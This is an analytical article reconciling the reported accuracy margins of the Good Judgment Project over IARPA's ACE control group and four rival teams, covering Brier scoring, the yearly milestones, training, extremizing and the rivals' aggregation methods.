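# The Good Judgment Project's margin over the control group and rival teams in IARPA's ACE forecasting tournament, 2011–2015

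## What IARPA asked the teams to beat (2010–2011)

The Good Judgment Project (GJP) was a research team that won a forecasting tournament run by the US intelligence community from 2011 to 2015. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led it from the University of Pennsylvania and the University of California, Berkeley. Thousands of volunteers estimated the probabilities of events in world politics and economics, and GJP combined their estimates into one forecast per question. In *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, Kokotajlo (2019) collected published figures for GJP's lead over the official benchmark and the rival teams. The figures range from 30% to 78%, and they do not all compare the same things. Interpreting them requires knowing what score IARPA used, which group it measured the teams against and how much improvement it had asked for.

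The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research agency of the intelligence community, sponsored the tournament as part of its Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) programme. In the agencies' vocabulary, an "estimate" is a forecast, and a "contingent estimate" is a forecast of what will follow if some other event or action comes first. "Aggregative" refers to combining many people's judgments. Explaining the motive to prospective bidders on 19 May 2010, the programme manager, Jason Matheny, said that the agencies usually forecast in words, relied on single analysts or small groups, and seldom measured how far their analysts disagreed (Matheny 2010, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)*). IARPA's formal call for proposals, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program* (2010), followed on 30 June and set out the rules and targets.

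### How the tournament worked

IARPA planned four one-year periods and tied the funding of each later year to performance. It expected to start in the autumn of 2010 and finish in 2014, but the first season opened in September 2011 and the last ended in 2015. Five teams entered. One early question, released on 9 September 2011, was "Who will be inaugurated as President of Russia in 2012?" (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019, *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*).

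Each team recruited its own forecasters. IARPA expected pools of hundreds to thousands of people and told the teams to keep their participants out of other ACE studies so that it could distinguish the teams' performances. All teams received identical questions. IARPA planned about 100 a year, with horizons of one month to a year or more, and the teams could nominate some of them. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), a study of GJP's data, reports 498 closed questions over the four seasons, or about 125 a year, somewhat more than planned.

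Within these limits, the teams could choose how to question their forecasters, what feedback to give them and how to combine their answers. They could not pay forecasters for accuracy, and any reimbursement for time had to be small and the same for everyone. IARPA judged each team on its aggregate forecast, the single probability it produced from all its forecasters' judgments. According to *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a US government case study, the teams sent their forecasts every day to an independent evaluator, who scored them against what happened.

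IARPA scored forecasts daily and averaged their accuracy over the life of each question, from the day the teams received it until the forecast expired. A team that reached the right answer only in the last week therefore gained little from it. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes the winner as whoever found the "fastest methods" of moving probabilities towards 0 for things that did not happen and towards 1 for things that did.

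### The Brier score

In the announcement, IARPA calls its main measure the "mean quadratic score". Most later writers call it the Brier score, and *Deep Neural Ranking for Crowdsourced Geopolitical Event Forecasting* (2018) treats the two names as equivalent. It is the sum of the squared differences between the probability given to each possible outcome and the actual result, which is 1 if that outcome occurred and 0 if it did not, so a lower score is better.

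A team that gives an event a 90% chance of happening gives it a 10% chance of not happening. If the event happens, the team scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. If it doesn't, the team scores (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62. A forecast of 50% scores 0.50 either way. Scores range from 0, for complete confidence in the right answer, to 2, for complete confidence in the wrong one.

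These scores are averaged over the days a question is open. If a question stays open for 100 days and the event happens, a team that says 50% for the first 50 days and 90% for the rest averages 0.26. A team that moves from 50% to 90% after ten days averages about 0.07, although both teams said 90% throughout the second half.

The score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* but reports *q*, the expected score is 2[*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²], which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Someone who believes and reports 70% has an expected score of 0.42. Exaggerating to 90% or hedging to 50% raises it to 0.50.

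The score for uninformed guessing depends on how many possible answers a question has. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), which reports on a later IARPA programme, gives the score for spreading probability evenly over *C* answers as (*C* − 1)/*C*, or 0.50 for two answers and 0.67 for three. Kokotajlo puts the score for such guessing at 0.53 on one set of GJP's second-year questions, about what one would expect if most had two answers and a few had more.

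*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014), which analyses ACE forecasts, uses a scale from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 2. On a two-outcome question, this means squaring the error once rather than once for each outcome, so the 90% forecast above scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong. Papers sometimes mix the two scales within a single passage. Mellers and colleagues define the score as a sum over both outcomes and apply it to a 60% forecast that Bashar al-Assad would stay in power in Syria. Their formula gives 0.32 if he stayed and 0.72 if he fell, but they print 0.16 and 0.36, the values on the 0–1 scale.

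The choice of scale doesn't affect percentage differences, because halving every score leaves the ratios unchanged. A drop from 0.40 to 0.32 is 20%, and so is a drop from 0.20 to 0.16. Raw scores and raw differences do depend on the scale, so comparing them across papers requires checking which scale each paper uses.

### The benchmark

IARPA's benchmark for the teams was the plain average of a crowd's forecasts, not chance or the typical forecaster. The government's test team was to recruit a separate population of forecasters, ask them the same kind of questions and average their answers with equal weights. IARPA called this an "unweighted linear opinion pool". These forecasters are known in later accounts as the official control group.

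IARPA had reasons to consider a plain average a demanding benchmark. Research on judgment had found that single experts and deliberating groups were consistently less accurate than methods that combine many independent judgments mathematically. Two such methods, the unweighted average and the conventional prediction market (in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs), had proved hard to beat in many fields. IARPA wanted methods substantially more accurate than either, and refused proposals that merely offered one of them. But its yearly targets refer only to the average.

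The average was hard to beat partly because, under the Brier score, an averaged forecast can never do worse than its contributors do on average. If three forecasters give an event 90%, 60% and 30% and it happens, they score 0.02, 0.32 and 0.98, a mean of 0.44. Their average forecast, 60%, scores 0.32. If the event does not happen, their mean score is 0.84 and the average forecast scores 0.72. The gain is 0.12 in both cases because it depends only on how far the forecasters disagree. A team that beat the benchmark by 20% had therefore beaten the average member of the control group by more than 20%, unless the group was unanimous.

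A plain average gives the worst forecaster as much weight as the best, and IARPA saw room for improvement. Recent studies suggested that weighting forecasters by their past performance, cognitive style, aversion to risk or predictions of what other forecasters know could make the combined forecast more accurate. Nobody had yet tuned such weights on detailed data about large numbers of forecasters, and ACE was meant to supply that data.

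The control group and the teams drew on different people, so a team that attracted better forecasters than the government did would have an advantage before it combined any forecasts. IARPA recognized this problem. It asked for pools that resembled the intelligence agencies' own analysts in their diversity of education and background, and it warned that methods that depended heavily on who was recruited would probably not work inside the agencies. But it did not require the pools to be equally good, and such a rule would probably have been impossible to enforce on volunteers.

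Tetlock and colleagues later described the control group as forecasters "randomly assigned to a working-alone, no-training condition". That fits the experiments GJP ran inside its own pool, where it assigned volunteers at random to different conditions, better than it fits a population that the government recruited separately. The difference affects the size of any margin, because a comparison with the government's pool includes the advantage of good recruiting, which random assignment within one pool removes. The announcement is the better authority on the benchmark as IARPA specified it.

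### The milestones

IARPA set a milestone for the end of each year as a percentage improvement over the government's average: 20% in Year 1, 35% in Year 2, 50% in Year 3 and "50+" in Year 4. If the benchmark score were 0.40, a team would have to reach 0.32 in the first year (0.40 × 0.80), 0.26 in the second (0.40 × 0.65), 0.20 in the third (0.40 × 0.50) and 0.20 or lower in the fourth.

To interpret these scores, Kokotajlo considers a forecaster who always puts 80% on one of two outcomes and is right 80% of the time. That forecaster scores 0.32. By the same calculation, a score of 0.40 corresponds to being about 72% confident and right 72% of the time, 0.26 to about 85%, and 0.20 to about 89%. Halving the benchmark's score from 0.40 to 0.20 therefore meant raising both confidence and accuracy from about 72% to about 89%.

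IARPA planned to make the questions harder as the targets rose. The Year 1 questions were all unconditional. From Year 2 it planned to add conditional ones, such as what the eurozone's growth rate would be if a particular country defaulted on its debt. In Year 4 it also meant to test the methods on the agencies' own analysts, which may be why it kept that year's target at 50% or more instead of setting a new figure.

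A percentage target fixes the ratio between two Brier scores but not the absolute difference between them. A 50% improvement is a difference of 0.05 on easy questions, where the benchmark might score 0.10, and 0.20 on harder ones, where it might score 0.40. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) calls percentage differences in the Brier score "a fairly arbitrary unit", which seems fair for comparisons between seasons with different questions.

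There are two other versions of the targets. At the May briefing, Matheny presented a five-year plan that called for 65% in the fourth year and more in the fifth. According to his slides, the formal announcement would override anything presented that day, so the 65% target lapsed when the announcement came out six weeks later. After the tournament, Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, recalled a steadier climb of 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. The table compares the three versions and gives the score each would require against a benchmark of 0.40.

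| Year | Matheny's briefing, May 2010 | IARPA's announcement, June 2010 | Tetlock's recollection, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% (0.32) | 20% (0.32) | 20% (0.32) |
| 2 | 35% (0.26) | 35% (0.26) | 30% (0.28) |
| 3 | 50% (0.20) | 50% (0.20) | 40% (0.24) |
| 4 | 65% (0.14) | 50+ (0.20 or lower) | 50% (0.20) |
| 5 | 65+% (0.14 or lower) | none | none |

The book *Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, appears to give only the first and last targets. *Superforecasting Notes*, a reader's summary, reports them as 20% in the first year and 50% in the fourth, which agrees with both the announcement and Tetlock's recollection. The government's case study gives a single objective of "more than 50 percent".

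The announcement is the primary document, since IARPA issued it before the tournament to invite bids and set their terms. IARPA could have changed the targets in the contracts it signed afterwards, but Tetlock mentions no such change, and a slip of memory while speaking to a class is the simpler explanation. The discrepancy is small, but it could affect whether a team met its target. With the benchmark at 0.40, a team that scored 0.27 in Year 2 would have passed the target Tetlock remembered and failed the one IARPA published. Later accounts also treat 50% as the goal for the fourth year, but the announcement required it by the end of the third.

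### Two meanings of "X% better"

All these calculations assume that "20% better" means a score 20% lower than the benchmark's. The phrase can also mean that the benchmark's score is 20% higher than the team's. If the benchmark scores 0.40 and a team scores 0.32, the gap of 0.08 is 20% of the benchmark's score but 25% of the team's.

The gap between the two readings widens as the margin grows. If IARPA had meant that the benchmark's score should be X% higher than the team's, the targets against a benchmark score of 0.40 would have been about 0.33, 0.30 and 0.27 instead of 0.32, 0.26 and 0.20. A team could then have met the 50% milestone with a score only a third below the benchmark's, and a team whose score was half the benchmark's could have claimed a 100% improvement.

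Some readers of the later results were unsure what the percentages meant. The opening post of a 2016 forum thread, *What was the result of the IARPA prediction contest (2010-2015)?*, asked whether "10% better" meant that one group's Brier score was 90% of the other's, and one reply doubted that the unit was always the same. Kokotajlo compared Tetlock's percentages with a table of results and inferred that "X% better" meant an X% lower score.

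The announcement gives no formula, but its wording supports that reading. IARPA refers to the "percent difference" of a method's scores "over those of" the unweighted average, which it abbreviates as ULinOP, and heads the row of targets "% improvement over Government's ULinOP". A percentage difference over a score ordinarily uses that score as the base, which here is the government's. On this reading, a team met the 50% milestone if its error, measured by the Brier score, was at most half the control group's.

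## The first two seasons against the control group (2011–2013)

The first season ran from September 2011 to April 2012 and the second from June 2012 to April 2013. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) gives the fullest account of GJP's work in both. Its scores cover the 85 questions that closed in Year 1 and the 114 in Year 2, close to the 100 a year IARPA had planned. Questions stayed open for an average of 102 days.

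GJP started Year 1 with 2,246 forecasters, of whom 1,593 stated probabilities directly and 653 traded in prediction markets. It started Year 2 with 1,648, of whom 943 stated probabilities and 705 traded. GJP recruited them through professional societies, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. Entrants needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political tests, which probably put off people with only a passing interest. Nearly two-thirds had some postgraduate training. GJP paid them $150 for the first season and $250 for the second, regardless of their accuracy.

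### The reported margins

The highest figure comes from *Superforecasting*, which says in a passage quoted by Kokotajlo that GJP beat "the official control group" by 60% in Year 1 and 78% in Year 2. The government's case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, reports an improvement of about 70% over the benchmark after two years. Steven Rieber, who managed ACE for IARPA, gave a more cautious "more than 50%" and called it the largest improvement in the literature on judgmental forecasting. His statement is in Longterm Wiki's *The First Championship Season*, a copy of a page by Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of GJP. Tetlock and colleagues, writing in 2014 about the tournament "of 2011 through 2013", give 60%.

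| Source | Period | Reported margin | IARPA's milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Superforecasting* | Year 1 | 60% | 20% |
| *Superforecasting* | Year 2 | 78% | 35% |
| Government case study | After two years | About 70% | 35% |
| Tetlock and colleagues | 2011–2013 | 60% | 35% |
| Rieber | Not stated | More than 50% | 50% or more by Year 4 |

GJP was far ahead of schedule on any of these figures. Its reported Year 1 margin was three times what IARPA asked for that season and already above the 50% the agency wanted by the end of the tournament. Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’*, for which Rieber gave an interview, likewise reports that GJP met the final year's accuracy requirement by the end of the first year.

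### Why the figures differ

The reported margins differ partly because they cover different seasons. If the benchmark's score was about the same in both years, weighting the first season's 60% by its 85 questions and the second's 78% by its 114 gives a combined margin of 70%, which is the case study's figure. Rieber's "more than 50%" is compatible with all the others and may only mean that GJP had passed the 50% target. The 60% from Tetlock and colleagues does not fit this explanation, because it covers both seasons but equals the book's figure for the first.

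The figures may also refer to different GJP forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues credit their 60% to GJP's "best wisdom-of-the-crowd algorithms", but don't specify whether these produced the official daily forecasts or GJP identified them as the best afterwards. An algorithm picked with hindsight should have a larger margin than the official one, so picking one that way would not explain a lower figure.

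Another candidate is the plain average of the superforecasters, roughly the top 2% of GJP's forecasters. Tetlock and colleagues report that this average "handily beat" IARPA's Year 4 goals in Year 2. According to Longterm Wiki, the superforecasters' median forecast was almost exactly as accurate as GJP's best algorithm, which also used data from 1,200 other people. Scoring one instead of the other would therefore have changed the Year 2 margin very little.

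IARPA had planned a separate official comparison group, but GJP also had its own, which fits the "working-alone, no-training condition" that Tetlock and colleagues describe. In Year 1, GJP randomly assigned its 1,593 survey forecasters to nine conditions, in one of which they worked alone without training. Ungar, Mellors and colleagues (2012) call forecasters who worked independently "Control" in *The Good Judgment Project*, their report on that season.

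A chart in the same report shows the equally weighted average forecasts of two control groups. The caption describes "Other Control" as "a less good (or less involved) pool of forecasters" and "TGJ Control" as GJP's own, better pool. "Other Control" is most likely the government's group, although Ungar and colleagues do not identify it. If it is, a given GJP forecast would have a smaller margin over GJP's own control group than over the government's.

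The wording of the 60% claim fits a comparison within GJP's own experiment better than one with the official control group, but the published record does not settle which was meant. In their 2019 chapter, Mellers and colleagues write that GJP's algorithm beat the simple mean of "a control condition" by "as much as 60%". If GJP beat the official group by 78%, that upper limit would be wrong for the official group, which suggests an internal comparison. But Tetlock and colleagues give their 60% in the same sentence as GJP's lead over the other teams, which looks like a report of official results.

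An internal margin of 60% would be compatible with a somewhat higher official margin. For example, if the official group scored 0.40 and GJP's untrained volunteers, averaged in the same way, scored 10% better, at 0.36, then a forecast 60% below the volunteers' score would be 0.144, which is 64% below the official group's. For the official margin to reach the case study's 70%, GJP's volunteers would have needed to score 25% better than the official group.

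Readers have also confused the control group with the intelligence analysts who had access to classified information. One participant in the 2016 forum thread *What was the result of the IARPA prediction contest (2010-2015)?* had for years assumed they were the same. *Superforecasting* mentions the analysts separately from the official control group, so the 60% and 78% are not margins over the analysts.

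### Training, teams and superforecasters

GJP used its volunteers both to compete and to test ways of improving forecasts. In Year 1 it tested two training modules of about 45 minutes each. Scenario training taught people to imagine a wider range of futures and to use decision trees. Probability training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average existing estimates from polls and models, and to watch for overconfidence.

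Forecasters with probability training were more accurate than those with scenario training, who were more accurate than those with none. GJP kept only probability training for Year 2, and it improved accuracy again. According to the government's case study, the training improved individual accuracy by about 10%. The Year 2 experiment may understate the effect, because some of the "untrained" forecasters had taken scenario training the year before.

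Working in teams also improved accuracy. GJP put forecasters into online teams of up to 25 people in Year 1 and up to 15 in Year 2, where they could share news articles and criticize each other's reasoning. In Year 1 it compared them with people who worked alone but could see the distribution of others' forecasts, and with people who worked entirely alone. Team members were the most accurate, and those who worked entirely alone were the least. Teams could have done worse, because discussion can make people copy each other's mistakes, which then no longer cancel out in the average.

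For Year 2, GJP placed the 60 best performers of the first season, five from each experimental condition, in five teams of twelve. These were the first superforecasters. The group outperformed every other condition and did not regress towards the mean, although some experts GJP consulted had expected it to. Its members also worked much harder than those in ordinary teams, making an average of 7.8 predictions per question compared with 1.6, and answering 95 questions each instead of 61.

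This part of GJP's work was not a randomized experiment. GJP gave the 60 forecasters a flattering title and talented teammates at the same time, and did not set aside equally good forecasters for comparison. The results are strong evidence that the best forecasters of Year 1 had skill, but they don't show how much the elite teams added to it. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledged part of the problem and proposed testing how superforecasters would perform without the label.

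### Weighting and extremizing

GJP then had to combine thousands of individual forecasts into one. Its algorithms weighted forecasters, at first by their scores on tests of intelligence and political knowledge, and later by their past accuracy and effort. They also discounted old forecasts, which mattered because most people rarely updated theirs. In the Year 1 report, Ungar and colleagues found that the test-based weights helped least and that a third step, extremizing, helped most.

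Extremizing means pushing the averaged probability closer to 0 or 1. Suppose half the forecasters know enough to put an event at 90% and the other half know nothing and say 50%. The uninformed half pull the average down to 70%, although nobody has evidence against the 90%.

GJP corrected for this by raising the odds to a power. An average of 70% is odds of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33 to 1. Raising these odds to the power 2.6 gives about 9 to 1, or 90%, which is the example in the government's case study. The example in *Superforecasting* is milder, from 70% to 85%, which corresponds to a power of about 2. Ungar and colleagues used powers of 3 to 4 in Year 1, enough to move 70% to between 93% and 97%.

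Making an average forecast more extreme can improve or worsen its score, depending on how often the events happen. For an average forecast of 70%, if the events happen 90% of the time, raising the forecast to 90% improves the expected Brier score from 0.26 to 0.18, or by 31%. If they happen only 70% of the time, the same adjustment worsens the score from 0.42 to 0.50.

Even good forecasters can score badly when they are confident and wrong. One Year 1 question asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. GJP's best forecasters started at about 20% and lowered their estimates as the deadline approached. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams' scores averaged 1.44, worse than the 1.31 average for untrained people working alone.

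How much to extremize also depends on how much information the forecasters already share. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, by Satopää and colleagues, explains that superforecasters need little or no extremizing because they are well informed and pool what they know, so each forecast already contains most of the group's information. On 123 questions from Year 2, an aggregation method that allows for overlapping information improved on the superforecasters' plain average by only 7%, from 0.132 to 0.123 on the 0–1 scale.

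Extremizing may have improved GJP's forecasts less than the scores suggest. Kokotajlo reports one expert's view that more recent data make extremizing's success in the tournament look like a fluke. Extremizing can also be expected to bring small gains most of the time and large losses occasionally, so a few good seasons could make it look better than it is.

The other reason is that scores were averaged over the days a question was open. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* proves that this kind of averaging can reward exaggeration when an event would close its question early. For example, an event might have a 60% chance of happening during the first half of a question's life and no chance afterwards. The early forecasts make up the whole score if the event happens, because the question closes at once, but only half the score if it doesn't. A forecaster who says 75% at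 the start therefore gets an expected score about 11% better than one who honestly says 60%.

An algorithm tuned on past scores could learn to exploit this without anyone intending it, while the control group's plain average could not. In their paper, Sempere and Lawsen don't show that GJP gained an undeserved advantage, but they consider one of 10% to 20% possible. They think GJP would have won anyway.

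### The 10–10–10–35 breakdown

Tetlock and colleagues divide GJP's advantage into four parts, each with its own baseline:

| Source of advantage | Approximate gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting and keeping better forecasters | 10% | Forecasters in the other research programmes |
| Training | 10% | GJP forecasters without training |
| Teams and prediction markets | 10% | Forecasters working alone |
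| Statistical aggregation, including extremizing | 35% | An unweighted average of forecasts |

The sum of the parts, 65%, is not a valid estimate of the total improvement, even though it is close to the reported 60%. The recruiting gain is measured against the other programmes' forecasters, not the official control group, so it belongs to a different comparison. Successive percentage improvements also multiply rather than add. Starting from untrained GJP forecasters working alone, gains of 10%, 10% and 35% would leave 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.65 = 0.53 of the original score, an improvement of 47%.

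Even that assumes that the gains are independent and that an improvement in individual forecasts carries over fully to their average. The improvement may not carry over fully, because team members who share information become more accurate but also make more similar forecasts, so averaging and extremizing can add less. The list also has no separate entry for the superforecaster teams, who may account for part of the gap between 47% and the reported margins.

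### A check against individual scores

The individual results in Mellers and colleagues (2014) give a rough idea of whether such large margins are plausible. These are the average Brier scores for Year 2, on questions that stayed open for at least a month:

| GJP forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Individuals, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
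| Teams, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Teams, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The superforecasters' average score was 46% below that of untrained individuals in the first week and 73% below in the last. The percentage grew because everyone's scores fell as the outcomes became clearer, while the absolute gap narrowed only slightly, from 0.21 to 0.19.

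The table's figures are averages of individual scores within GJP, whereas the official comparison was between combined forecasts. Combining forecasts would have improved the scores on both sides. Still, the table makes a margin of 50% or 60% easy to believe, because GJP's best forecasters had roughly that advantage over its untrained ones before any algorithm was applied.

The 78% is harder to reconcile with these scores. Even if the control group had scored 0.53, no better than uninformed guessing, GJP would have needed a score of about 0.12 (0.53 × 0.22) over the whole life of the questions. Individual superforecasters got below 0.12 only in the last week. Averaging their forecasts would have helped, but Satopää and colleagues describe those forecasts as "highly convergent", and averaging helps little when forecasters agree. The table leaves out shorter questions, which might have been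 easier.

Kokotajlo noticed a related problem in *Superforecasting*. The best individual in Year 2, Doug Lorch, scored 0.14 and beat the control group by "more than 60%". The book also appears to describe him as the only person who beat GJP's algorithm that year, which is odd if the algorithm's own margin over the control group was 78%. An algorithm that scored worse than 0.14 could have beaten the control group by no more than 74% if the control group scored 0.53, or 65% if it scored 0.40. The comparison may be unfair to the algorithm, because Lorch could choose which questions to answer, while GJP's official forecast had to cover them all.

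## The four rival teams and the end of their funding in 2013

On the programme's web page, Matheny listed the lead contractors of GJP's four rival teams as Applied Research Associates, Charles Stark Draper Laboratory, George Mason University and Jacobs Strategic Solutions. The University of Michigan and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) each had a professor on a rival team, but neither university led one. Popular accounts nonetheless name both universities among the teams GJP beat.

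MIT's connection was through Draper, a research laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In a press release, Draper (2011) named Drazen Prelec, who taught management, economics and cognitive science at MIT, as a member of its team. Michigan's connection was through Jacobs, an engineering company. Washington Technology's *Jacobs works to boost ODNI’s forecasting capabilities* (2011) lists Scott Page among the company's partners, and *Characterizing and Aggregating Agent Estimates*, by Parunak, Brueckner and colleagues, gives a University of Michigan address for Page. Jacobs also ran its project from Ann Arbor, the university's home town, according to its appeal for volunteers on SciStarter, a citizen-science website.

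Applied Research Associates worked with psychologists at UC Irvine and Fordham University. UC Irvine's *U.S. intelligence tests crowd-sourcing against its experts* (2012) names Mark Steyvers, Michael Lee and Bill Batchelder as leaders of the research there and directs volunteers to the contractor's website, Forecasting ACE. David Budescu and Eva Chen used the site's data to develop a new way of weighting forecasters. They were at Fordham when they drafted *Identifying expertise and using it to extract the Wisdom of the Crowds*. George Mason University led its own team and listed its partners when it announced the contract (George Mason University, 2011).

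| Lead contractor | Project | Universities and colleges | Main idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Research Associates | Forecasting ACE | Fordham, UC Irvine | Weight forecasters by how much they improve the crowd's forecast |
| Draper | SPADE | MIT, Illinois, Mercyhurst | Weight forecasters by surprising agreement among them |
| George Mason | DAGGRE | George Mason, James Madison, Melbourne, Mercyhurst | Run a prediction market that links related questions |
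| Jacobs | INFORMED | Michigan, Mercyhurst | Weight forecasts by the reasoning behind them |

Mercyhurst, a Pennsylvania college with a centre for intelligence training, belonged to three of the four teams. IARPA required the teams to keep their volunteer forecasters separate, but not their researchers.

### The rivals' methods

George Mason's volunteers traded in a prediction market without needing anyone to take the other side of a bet. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2013) explains that a trader in this kind of market changes the displayed probability and gains or loses points depending on whether the change improves the forecast. Under the team's logarithmic rule, a trader who moves a forecast from 50% to 70% gains ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.34 points if the event happens and loses ln(0.5/0.3) = 0.51 if it doesn't. A trader who believes the chance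 is 70% does best, on average, by moving the forecast to 70%. The market always displays a single probability, so the team had a forecast to send IARPA every day.

The team also wanted to use the connections between questions. *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (2012) gives the example of the Democrats winning Ohio and Pennsylvania. These results are correlated, so news about one state should change the forecast for the other. A Bayesian network, which maps how events depend on each other, can make that adjustment automatically.

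Berea, Maxwell and Twardy (2012), in *Improving Forecasting Accuracy Using Bayesian Network Decomposition in Prediction Markets*, tested a Bayesian network on whether Greece would leave the European Union by 1 June 2012. The network linked this question to whether Germany would vote to eject Greece and whether Greece would withdraw. Over the last two months, the market's average Brier score was 0.0025 and the network's was 0.0001, even when the network could not forecast below the traders' minimum of 1%. The market already put the chance of an exit below 10%, however, which left almost no room for improvement, and one question is too few to judge a method.

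George Mason's market was poorly matched to the tournament. Its main advantage was handling many combinations of events at once, but IARPA had specified that its conditional questions would not require such combinatorial methods.

Berea and colleagues also report that their ordinary market, without the network, "substantially beat a baseline linear opinion pool" in the first year. They give no figure and don't say whose forecasts went into the pool. The phrase resembles IARPA's name for its official benchmark but is also a standard term for any average of probabilities.

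The Fordham researchers tried to identify the most useful members of a crowd. In *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, Budescu and Chen (2014) measured each person's contribution by recalculating the crowd's score without that person. They converted Brier scores to a scale on which 100 is perfect and 0 is the worst. Suppose three people give an event 90%, 60% and 30%, and it happens. Their average of 60% scores 84. Without the first person, the average falls to 45% and scores about 70, so that person contributed about +14. Without the third, it rises to 75% and scores about 94, so that person contributed about −10. The second person's contribution is zero because removing them leaves the average unchanged.

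Budescu and Chen averaged each person's contributions over past questions, dropped everyone whose average was not positive, and weighted the rest by the size of their contributions. The method favours people who are right when most of the crowd is wrong. Ordinary accuracy scores are less useful for finding such people, because nearly everyone does well on easy questions and badly on hard ones.

The method beat both the unweighted average and weights based on individuals' past scores. The unweighted average came from the team's own 1,233 forecasters, not the official control group. Budescu and Chen also used only each person's last forecast on a question, whereas IARPA scored the teams every day. Their result is good evidence for contribution weighting, but it does not show how the team did in the tournament.

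Draper built on a method of Prelec's that gives the highest scores to analysts whose predictions show surprising agreement. Prelec's best-known version asks people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. If 30% of people choose an answer that the group expected only 20% to choose, the answer is surprisingly common, which counts as a sign of knowledge. Two other team members, Sarah Miller and Alex Kirlik, had studied how to combine experts with algorithms and had tested their ideas on baseball predictions.

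Jacobs planned to weight forecasts by the mental models experts used to reach them and by facts about the experts themselves. One reason is that ten people who all rely on the same opinion poll provide little more information than one. Neither Jacobs nor Draper appears to have published a comparison with an unweighted average.

### GJP's leads over the rivals

Tetlock and colleagues put GJP's lead over "other teams" at 40%, while *Superforecasting* gives a range of 30% to 70%. According to Good Judgment Inc.'s page, which Longterm Wiki copies, the median of the superforecasters' forecasts was 35% to 72% more accurate than any other team's. The two ranges are so similar that they may describe the same season, with slightly different GJP forecasts.

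All three figures come from GJP, the winning team. The government's case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, provides a partial check, reporting that after two years GJP had improved on the benchmark by about 70%, more than the other four teams combined.

The rivals' official scores are unpublished, but these figures allow a rough estimate. If the benchmark's score is 1, a 70% improvement gives GJP a score of 0.30. A 35% lead means GJP's score was 65% of the rival's, so the rival scored about 0.46 (0.30/0.65). The table shows the results of the same calculation for the other leads.

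| GJP's lead over a rival | Rival's score (benchmark = 1) | Rival's improvement on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.43 | 57% |
| 35% | 0.46 | 54% |
| 40% | 0.50 | 50% |
| 70% | 1.00 | None |
| 72% | 1.07 | 7% worse |

The estimate assumes that the case study's 70% figure and the leads cover the same questions, and that "more accurate" by a given percentage means a Brier score lower than the rival's by that percentage. For the 35% and 72% leads, it also assumes that the superforecasters' median scored about the same as GJP's official forecast, which fits Good Judgment Inc.'s account.

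If "combined" means the sum of the four improvements, the 35–72% range can be consistent with the case study's statement, but only just. The best rival's 54% and the worst rival's −7% add up to 47%. The other two teams could have added no more than 23 percentage points between them, or about 11 points each. One rival would have done well, and the other three would have barely beaten a plain average, if at all.

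On this reading, 40% cannot be GJP's typical lead over its rivals, because four rivals at 50% each would have a combined improvement of 200%. The figure is more likely GJP's lead over the second-placed team.

If the best rival was at 0.46, it was also well ahead of schedule, since IARPA wanted a 35% improvement by the end of Year 2 and 50% a year later. That is hard to reconcile with IARPA dropping the team, or with Rieber's description of GJP's "more than 50%" as the largest improvement in the literature. If GJP's improvement was only 50%, the best rival's was 23%, which is below the Year 2 target. But the worst rival's score would then have been 79% higher than the benchmark's, an extraordinary failure for any method of combining forecasts.

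The 78% margin in *Superforecasting* has a different problem. It would put the best rival's improvement at 66% and the worst's at 21%, so the four rivals' improvements would add up to at least 129%, far more than GJP's.

*HFC Proposers' Day* (Goldstein 2016), an IARPA briefing for a later programme, gives ACE's Brier score as about 0.15, which allows another check on the margins. If that score was 35% to 72% lower than the rivals' scores, the rivals scored between 0.23 and 0.54. The higher figure is about what uninformed guessing would score. If it was 70% lower than the benchmark's score, the benchmark scored 0.50, which is also close to guessing, and a crowd's average should do better than that. Goldstein does not say which season the 0.15 comes from, so it may reflect easier questions. Otherwise, either the 70% or the 72% is probably too high, or they compare different things.

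### Why IARPA stopped funding the rivals

IARPA decided each year, at its "sole discretion", whether to renew each team's contract. The decision depended on the programme's priorities and the money available as well as on performance, so a team could meet its milestone and still lose its funding. Teams that offered "only minor enhancements" to existing methods would not continue.

The rival teams had large contracts at stake. George Mason's first award was $2.2 million, and its contract would have been worth nearly $8.2 million over four years. Jacobs's contract could have been worth about $11 million, according to Washington Technology. The whole programme's budget was $50 million, according to a Los Angeles Times article that UC Irvine reproduced in part.

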